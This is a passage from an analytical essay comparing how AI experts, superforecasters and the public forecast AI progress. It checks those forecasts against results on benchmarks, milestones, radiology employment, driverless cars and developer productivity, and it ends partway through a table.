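Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasting questions for which a higher or lower number clearly meant more progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of them, more on 21%, and about the same on the rest. Superforecasters were much closer to the experts. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 69% of the questions, and they expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%.

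These percentages don't show how large the differences were. In a random pairing of an expert with a member of the public, the expert would give the faster forecast about 58 times in 100, if there were no ties. Against a superforecaster, it would be about 55 times in 100. On individual questions the gaps could be much larger, and they didn't all go the same way:

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
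|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| AI-discovered share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The third row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports LEAP's survey of April and May 2026. By then superforecasters were no longer clearly more cautious than experts. Panelists who answered in both 2025 and 2026 rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology as important as electricity and 9 is one as important as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

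Experts expected slower progress than the public on some near-term questions. In 2025 the median member of the public expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 2.5% of recent drug sales in 2027, while the median expert expected 1.6%. Experts' knowledge of how long drug approval takes would explain the difference, though Murphy and colleagues don't test this. For 2040, which leaves enough time for approval, the experts' forecast was higher than the public's.

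Other surveys also disagree about whether experts expect faster progress than the public. In a 2024 study of 71 AI scenarios, Brauner and colleagues found that experts rated the scenarios more likely, on average, than the public did. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a survey by Toby Walsh in which two groups of experts gave median dates of 2061 and 2065 for human-level AI, while non-experts gave 2039. Walsh's non-experts were readers of an online article about a program that had beaten professional poker players, so they were probably more interested in AI than most people, and perhaps more impressed by it.

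The comparison among experts matters more for premise 1, which attributes the overconfidence to technical expertise. If learning how AI works made people expect faster progress, the computer scientists in LEAP should have forecast faster progress than the economists. Murphy and colleagues found no consistent difference among computer scientists, economists, company employees and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. The groups are small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences. Still, whatever makes the panel expect more progress than the public does seems to be common to people who work on AI in any capacity, including those who study its effects on wages.

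The experts also do not seem more certain than other people. For self-driving cars in 2030, their typical range ran from 8% to 35%, compared with 5% to 20% for the public and 4% to 20% for the superforecasters. In each case, the top of the range was about four to five times the bottom. All three ranges could be too narrow, which only the actual results can show.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

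The best-known result from LEAP is also the least reliable. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by the end of 2030, meaning AI that outdoes any software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops cures for cancer. The average member of the public gave it 26%. That would make rapid progress an exception to the public's usual caution. Gizmodo reported the result as a chance.

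The survey asked panelists to read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and then predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. That percentage can be very different from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose one panelist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. LEAP's scoring rule for this question penalises squared errors, so both should answer 23%, even though the first panelist's answer doesn't indicate how likely they think rapid progress is.

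*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post published the week the report came out, first criticised the report for omitting the words "best match" and later raised the problem with probabilities. One of the report's authors defended the design. Nobody can objectively score an opinion about whether progress was rapid, but the organisers can score and reward a prediction of what the panel will say. The blogger titotal, who had earlier criticised the *AI 2027* model, took up the argument. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

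The correction fixed the description of the answers but couldn't change how respondents had read the question. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it, and others probably did the same. The figures of 23% and 26% therefore mix predictions of a vote with estimates of a probability, in unknown proportions, so the three-point gap between experts and the public means little.

The forum post originally objected to the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The post calls this nearly AGI and argues that offering it as the lowest option may have pulled answers upward. The report's author replied that "best match" also covers anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. The evidence on premise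 1 is limited by this ambiguity. Experts expected 28% of the panel to choose "slow", but that could mean a complete stall or a good deal of progress, so the figure doesn't show how much weight they give to a stall.

### Speed and benefit

Optimism about AI can mean expecting it to advance quickly or expecting it to do good, and surveys often don't separate the two. Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys measured the second kind. In them, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Murphy and colleagues point out that Pew asked for opinions about AI's future impact, not for forecasts that could be checked. The gap between the two groups is therefore not evidence that experts expect faster progress.

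When LEAP asked a similar question in 2026, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected a positive effect, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who had put a lot of effort into earlier forecasting studies, which may explain why they were so much more hopeful than Pew's. Although superforecasters were the most hopeful group, they and the experts expected nearly the same impact by 2040. However, about 68% of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, close to the public's 67%.

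People who fear AI may expect powerful systems sooner than people who welcome them. Many people who work on catastrophic risks from AI do so because they think such systems are close. Critics who attribute fast forecasts to enthusiasm for the technology therefore have to explain why worried people make them too.

### Laboratory leaders and everyone else

The most confident public forecasts come from a few people who run AI companies. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Altman expected AGI within Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was almost certain to exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. That range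 is earlier than the forecast they quote from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expected AGI five to ten years from August 2025, possibly at the lower end.

Most of the panel expected much less. When a user wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Musk replied that the estimate was about right, while the median expert thought white-collar employment would grow slightly. In the 2026 survey, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

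Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare the leaders' statements directly with LEAP's questions. They also compare four individuals with the median of a large and divided group. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, but a quarter of experts gave at least 50% and a tenth gave at least 65%. The leaders' views may well lie within the panel's range, near its fast end, and their statements are poor evidence of what AI experts in general believe.

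### Why some experts expect more

The 2018 survey offers a small test of AI Impacts' suggestion that optimists are more likely to enter the field, because one of its three conferences was devoted to human-level AI. After accounting for job, region and gender, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at that conference expected AI able to do at least 90% of human tasks in about half the time that people at the two general conferences did. The range between their 10% and 90% dates was also about half as wide, which the researchers interpret as less uncertainty. But the range was about as wide in proportion to the expected wait, so these people were hardly more confident. A forecast of 25 years, give or take a factor of two, covers half as many years as a forecast of 50 years, give or take a factor of two, but is just as uncertain.

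Selection can also happen when people decide whether to answer a survey. About 7% of the people in LEAP's sampling frame took part. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight so that their share matched the invited group's. The main results hardly changed, so this imbalance did not distort them much. But reweighting can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded, such as finding AI exciting enough to answer questions about it every month.

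The AI Impacts survey of 2016 had a similar problem. Murphy and colleagues report that its respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than the researchers who didn't reply, and that both traits were associated with earlier predicted dates for human-level AI. This bias would make a survey's forecasts too early, but it also counts against premise 1, because the less experienced researchers within the field expected human-level AI sooner.

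Commercial incentives, which Narayanan and colleagues also blame, are the obvious explanation for the leaders' forecasts, and chief executives don't lose pay when their forecasts turn out wrong. LEAP's industry employees, who could win prizes for accuracy, forecast much like the rest of the panel. But only 8% of LEAP's respondents worked at the leading laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited, so the panel may underrepresent the people with the strongest commercial motive.

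It is hard to tell how much founders' early dates for AGI reflect their incentives. People who expect AGI soon have more reason than others to start a company to build it, and they would give early dates even if they gained nothing by it. Shane Legg predicted AGI in the late 2020s a decade before he co-founded DeepMind, when he had no such company to promote.

Media attention can explain why the public hears early dates more often than late ones. It explains less about what experts believe, unless bold claims also influence experts, and some evidence suggests they do. LEAP's experts who thought AI likely to help with a Millennium Prize Problem most often cited as their reason Hassabis's January 2025 remark that DeepMind was close to solving one. Most of the low forecasters ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk.

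The high forecasters may have been making good use of information. DeepMind reportedly had 20 people working on the problem for three years, and Hassabis knew how far they had got. Experts in general also follow the research more closely than the public does. If that is why experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in 2025, superforecasters should have moved toward the experts' view as the evidence became public. By the spring of 2026 they had, and on long software tasks they expected more progress than the experts did. However, the same shift would have occurred if both groups had been influenced by the same excitement.

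## Forecasts of test scores and milestones compared with results

By spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters had similar expectations for AI, but their agreement doesn't show that either group was right. Forecasts of test scores are the easiest to check, and overlooking the frictions in premise 3 should reduce experts' accuracy least on these forecasts.

### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests on which the best system then scored 6.9%.

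The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and Chinchilla reached 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% ranges. Video recognition improved slightly faster than they expected. Progress was slower than forecast on the fourth benchmark, which tests how well image classifiers resist inputs designed to fool them. The result was 66.6%, compared with a forecast of 70.4%.

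The miss on MATH was partly due to timing. The record score came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training in mathematics, and Google announced it on the last day that counted. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the record would have been about 7% and the same forecast would have been too high. But the forecasters didn't expect a score above 50% until 2025, so their forecast for the following year would still have been much too low.

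Sarma and colleagues' claim that AI experts in this experiment underestimated progress along with superforecasters is too strong for the first year. Hypermind's forecasters were mostly generalists, and the AI researchers whom Steinhardt thought even more pessimistic had only talked to him informally. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt changed his mind after seeing experts' formal forecasts. He ranked himself and Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, at the top, followed by the AI experts from a separate tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. He suspects that experts forecast better when they have to write down a number and have some money at stake. If so, critics shouldn't use experts' remarks in interviews to judge how well they forecast.

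Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022. By the following June, the best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, somewhat above his median for that test. He had also published his reasoning, so he could check that too. He had listed several ways MATH scores might rise and found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was about 18. He roughly estimated that 11 points came from GPT-4 being larger and better trained than its predecessors, and 8 from training on step-by-step solutions. He subtracted a point because the record-holding version of GPT-4 had less specialised training in mathematics than Minerva.

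He had earlier expected a larger and better-trained model to add only about 6 points, and had doubted that anyone would build one in time. So an expert who forecast well had still underrated scale, which critics say experts overrate. This is one person's analysis of one benchmark, but few forecasters have checked their reasoning in such detail.

### The persuasion tournament

The experts in Steinhardt's ranking came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The tournament also covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, so only some of the experts specialized in AI.

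By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Four of these were about AI's results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better on all four than the experts or the superforecasters expected. The experts had given these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

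The probabilities that a well-calibrated forecaster gives to results at least as good as the actual ones should average about 50% over many questions. With four unrelated questions, her average would be as low as the experts' 24.6% about 4% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about 0.1% of the time. But these four questions are related, because a better language model tends to do better on all of them. If the results were perfectly correlated, the questions would count as one, and the chances would be about 25% and 10%. The actual chances are somewhere in between. This is fairly strong evidence that the superforecasters were too pessimistic about AI, and weaker evidence that the experts were.

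Including the Olympiad question also biases the tally towards surprises. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. If they hadn't, the question of when AI would win gold would still have been open, and nobody would have counted it as a success for the pessimists. On the other three questions, which don't have this problem, the average probability given to the actual outcome was 30% for experts and 12% for superforecasters.

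Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million and 0.32 million. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about these climate technologies. This fits AI Impacts' suggestion that optimists are more likely to enter a field. The experts' better results on AI may therefore not be due entirely to their knowledge of it.

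### The survey for 2025

From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey solely about AI, asking for forecasts for the end of 2025. At the time, people were debating whether scaling had hit a wall, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Most of the 421 respondents had heard about the survey through social media or a newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030.

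They weren't a representative sample of AI experts. They followed the technology closely and expected it to transform the world within a few years, which should have made them especially likely to overestimate progress. The table compares their median forecasts on five benchmarks with the results, and includes the main numbers from the other exercises. For the persuasion tournament, it gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

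| Forecasters | Target | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | MATH | Experts 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3% | Happened |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | MMLU | Experts 25%, superforecasters 7.2% | Happened |
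| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | QuALITY | Experts 43.5%, superforecasters 20.1% | Happened |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Happened |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
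| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

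Respondents to the 2025 survey were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions roughly cancelled. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored about 25%, when the previous record was 2%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10% above it. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the results had overestimated by more than the later respondents. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast.

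Respondents who predicted too much progress on SWE-bench Verified argued that developers trained their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores rise quickly in the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly correct and isn't sure why the score fell short. One clue is that the median forecast of 88% required a single model to solve slightly more problems than all the models Epoch AI had tested, which had solved 87% between them. Some of the remaining problems may be flawed, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains the shortfall.

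Respondents predicted too little progress on Cybench. Some hadn't extended the existing trend. Many also thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores on a cybersecurity test, because high scores would suggest their models could carry out attacks. Critics want forecasters to consider social obstacles like this one, but doing so made this forecast worse.

Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted benchmark scores just as well as those who expected it by then. Their average accuracy was slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance. The benchmark results therefore can't show which group has the better date, although the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" indicate that HLMI is on track for 2030, the median respondent's date. The persuasion tournament similarly found no link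 between people's short-run accuracy and how much long-run existential risk they saw.

Three members of the AI Futures Project who shared their results finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, co-wrote *AI 2027*. Each did worst, relative to other respondents, on a benchmark where he had expected too much progress. Good forecasters who expect rapid AI progress can therefore still overestimate it, as critics describe, at least on individual questions.

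### Early results for 2026

The survey for 2026 closed on January 25, and nobody can score it fully until the year ends. Before then, a forecast of the year's best score can prove too low but not too high, so any early failures will make forecasters look too pessimistic. Some of the 2026 forecasts have already proved too low.

In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately afterwards, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four leading models before it had solved one each, for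 a total of three different problems. Each problem is worth nearly 7 points, so the forecast for 2026 was wrong by about three problems. The median expert was clearly too pessimistic about the score, but such a small test can't show precisely how much the models had improved.

The forecast of time horizons is based on more data. When LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours. The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every 216 days. METR's three doubling times for the 50% horizon are all shorter, ranging from 89 to 196 days. Starting from 1.5 hours, they would lead to horizons of about 10.9, 5.8 and 3.7 hours by the end of the year.

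On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already close to the experts' forecast, with more than seven months left in the forecast period. One strong model doesn't establish a faster trend. But these experts had expected slower growth than even METR's slowest trend, so they can't have overestimated progress by mechanically extrapolating that trend.

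In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra also writes that her January forecast of the 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved a run of theorems that summer, she concluded that this prediction had failed too, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

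### Milestones, and when to grade them

Earlier forecasts show less evidence that people underestimated AI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. It also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that the forecasts were biased towards faster progress. That analysis predates Minerva, ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the direction of error may depend on the years studied.

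The AI Impacts surveys provide a longer record. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences gave dates for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. Asterisk counted six errors in each direction in this set, but the dates in its table suggest that six milestones came sooner than the median forecast and seven or eight came later or were overdue, depending on how one treats a difference of half a year. Beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds was the only milestone the researchers had been 90% sure of that hadn't arrived by 2023.

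AI Impacts repeated the questions in summer 2022 with mostly different researchers. When Asterisk graded their answers in 2023, nine milestones had come sooner than forecast and none later. The earliest date in the new forecasts was 2024, so no milestone could yet have come later than forecast.

There is better evidence that the 2022 panel was too pessimistic. Eight of the 32 milestones arrived when the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of having done so. If the panel had been well calibrated, only about three should ever have arrived that early. The eight weren't independent, because ChatGPT reached five of the nine early milestones a few months after the survey. Three others had happened before the survey. For example, a poker program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, yet the panel's median date for that milestone was 2027. Some researchers may have assumed that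 they wouldn't be asked about something already achieved, and so interpreted the milestone as something harder. But they made similar errors about the milestones that ChatGPT reached, which their median forecasts had placed four to ten years away.

The accuracy of the 2016 panel may also have been partly luck. It expected AI to write a good history essay in 2023, which is when Asterisk's judges thought AI had done so. The 2022 panel, with six more years of evidence, said 2025. Over those six years, the forecast date for a typical milestone moved three years later. Asterisk suggests that researchers partly choose a delay that sounds reasonable for a hard but solvable problem, such as six years, and give about the same delay whenever someone asks. If so, the 2016 forecasts looked accurate because AI happened to advance at the right time.

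The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones, with a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order. Their most distant forecasts changed the most. In 2016 they predicted that AI would produce theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, but in 2022 they predicted 2037. In 2026, Cotra was considering whether AI had reached a similar standard.

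### Ranges that were too narrow

Overconfidence is sometimes visible before the results arrive. Late in 2024, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For numerical questions, he asked for a range they were 90% sure would contain the result. He asked, for example, what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

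Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, reports that many ranges on this question were narrow and in different places, so at most half of them can contain the right answer. A respondent with no idea could have answered 0 to 100% and been certain to be right. Carlini saw the same overconfidence on every question, and he thinks it affects people who expect AGI soon as well as those who dismiss AI as a fad. His respondents were readers of his website, so the result may not apply to experts in general.

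In the 2025 survey, by contrast, respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and about 81% of the ranges across the five benchmarks contained the actual score. The share varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The figure for OSWorld may be out of date, because Epoch AI later raised the actual score. On the survey's question about AI companies' revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the actual value.

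These results don't necessarily conflict. Fewer than two in five respondents to the 2025 survey gave a range, and those who took the trouble may have been more careful forecasters. They were also predicting scores about a year ahead, while Carlini asked about dates two to five years away. The good average also covers only five benchmarks, so one very different score could easily have changed it.

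The experts in the persuasion tournament seem to have been both overconfident and too pessimistic about AI progress. Steinhardt compared their forecasts for 2024 with Metaculus's forecasts from August 2023, which drew on another year of evidence. Each expert had given a score that they thought had only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Metaculus put the chance of exceeding the typical expert's figure at about 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. For the typical superforecaster's figure, the chances were about 25% and 50%. The experts' ranges were narrower than the superforecasters', but their forecasts still looked better because their medians were higher. Steinhardt attributes his own wider range to practice, since most novices underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be.

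### How far to trust the scores

Leaked test questions, or models tuned to one benchmark, can make scores rise faster than ability, so forecasters' underestimates of test scores don't necessarily mean that they underestimated AI. But this doesn't support the claim that experts expected scores to rise too quickly, because the forecasters were predicting the scores themselves. They also knew that developers target popular benchmarks, and those who relied on this to forecast SWE-bench Verified scores predicted too much progress.

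Flawed questions and incorrect answer keys have the opposite effect, because they keep even a good model from scoring 100%. A forecaster who ignores this limit will predict scores that are too high.

Small decisions about the rules can also determine whether a forecast looks too fast or too slow. The MATH result Steinhardt used was 69.6%. A version of the same system scored about ten points higher, but it didn't count because its developers had trained it on data that the rules excluded. A few weeks after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code reached 84.3%, which wouldn't have counted either because the original rules barred calculators. Steinhardt's median forecast was slightly above 69.6% but well below the other two scores.

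Sometimes the test changes between the forecast and the result. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year that respondents were forecasting, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. RE-Bench has seven tasks, but the final score in the 2025 survey came from only five. If a forecast matches a result from a different set of tasks, the match may be partly a coincidence.

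Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to estimate how much METR's January 2026 revision of its tasks affected the measured growth in its time horizons. For the seven systems METR measured on both sets of tasks, a doubling of the horizon on the old set corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A correct forecast of the trend on the old tasks would therefore seem too low when checked against the new ones. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 2.0 to 2.6, and comes from a single-author preprint. But the same problem could affect any long-range benchmark forecast.

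Another objection is that organisers choose benchmarks on which AI is improving quickly, so results are almost guaranteed to beat the forecasts. This is less of a problem if they choose the benchmark before anyone makes a forecast, because forecasters can see the fast progress and adjust. But if people pick out results afterwards because they were surprising, even good forecasters will look bad. The Olympiad question came close to being picked this way, because it could only enter the tally once AI had succeeded. The objection doesn't fit MATH well. When its creators released it, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

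Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, so several missed forecasts may provide little more evidence than one. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite closely correlated, perhaps because they partly reflect the same underlying ability. Results are also correlated across forecasting exercises, since the Hypermind contest and the persuasion tournament both included MATH and MMLU when language models were improving rapidly.

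### Whether extrapolation helped

None of these exercises sorted its AI forecasters by method, so none can show directly whether people who extend trends overestimate progress more than others do. But the persuasion tournament did compare forecasters with two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that predicted no change. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual superforecasters and experts beat neither rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

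The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. On AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate. The comparison is therefore good evidence that trends are hard to beat in general, but only modest evidence about AI.

In the 2025 survey, written explanations from a few dozen respondents suggest why some forecasts were more accurate than others. On Cybench, one of the main reasons forecasts were too low was that respondents did not extend the trend. On RE-Bench, respondents whose forecasts were close to the result relied somewhat more on past rates of improvement than those who forecast too high or too low. But different extrapolations gave different answers. On FrontierMath, respondents who gave too much weight to one sudden jump forecast too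 high. Some of the highest RE-Bench forecasts exceeded the maximum possible score of about 1.8, which respondents could have calculated from information in the survey.

Outsiders often cannot extrapolate from compute, the method that critics have most in mind. In Costa's sample of 62 AI systems, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the parameters private, had no compute estimate. Forecasters without these figures have to extend trends in the scores instead.

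A trend in scores can also be too short to forecast from. In 2021 researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, all with poor results, and extrapolating from those scores would have missed the jump to 50% as badly as the forecasters did. Steinhardt did better the following year by looking at the overall trend and estimating how much specific improvements might add. He left out the effect of training larger models on more text and the possibility that a new model might have less training in mathematics than an old one. He made up for some of these gaps by allowing for improvements he hadn't thought of.

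## Forecasts of AI's use and effects compared with results

In several of the recorded contests, AI systems scored higher on tests than forecasters expected. Critics who think experts expect too much of AI usually cite forecasts of what it will do outside the laboratory, such as replace radiologists, drive cars or write most software. The frictions in premise 3 should matter more for these forecasts than for test scores. The famous examples are a biased sample, though, because people mostly repeat old predictions that went wrong.

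### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The economist Joshua Gans, who attended, recalls no objection from the other two researchers on stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio. The argument seemed compelling at the time because deep learning had recently become famous for its success with images.

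The five-year period ended in 2021, and the ten-year period ends in 2026. Over that decade, the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10%. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55%, to 400, by 2025, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before.

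These figures are clearer evidence against Hinton's advice than against his prediction. Radiologists often spend five or six years in residency, so the present shortage would be worse if medical students had listened to him. But the number of radiologists doesn't measure whether people or machines read scans better. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even this narrower prediction, which by his own account came too early, would not have justified telling people to stop training.

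Several things have kept radiologists in work. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is unclear who would be liable if AI missed a diagnosis. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Demand has also grown, partly because Americans are older and better insured and partly because AI tools have made scans cheaper and faster to produce. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

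A forecaster could predict AI's abilities correctly and still be wrong about its effect on jobs. Suppose radiologists spend 60% of their time reading scans, and AI halves the time each scan takes. Each case then takes 30% less work, but if the number of cases grows by 43%, hospitals need as many radiologists as before.

### Driverless cars

The makers of driverless cars missed their deadlines mainly because the technology wasn't ready. In 2016 Ford said that by 2021 it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service. Argo AI, which was developing the technology for Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in April 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. When Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, it used a small fleet with an employee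 in every car.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. So some cars could drive themselves in some places by Musk's deadline. The hard part was making them reliable enough to do it everywhere. A car that needs help once every 1,000 miles can look impressive in a demonstration, but a fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need help 100 times a day.

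If driverless cars' share of American ride-hailing trips doubled every year from its level at the end of 2024, it would reach about 1% by the end of 2026. That is fast growth, but far behind what Ford and Tesla promised.

### Programmers who expected to be faster

Hinton and Musk were making public remarks, but in 2025 METR asked experts a carefully defined question and then measured the answer. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years.

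The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The researchers also described the experiment in detail to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, and offered them money for accurate forecasts.

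| | Change in time per task with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% less | |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less | |
| Forecast by the programmers | 24% less | |
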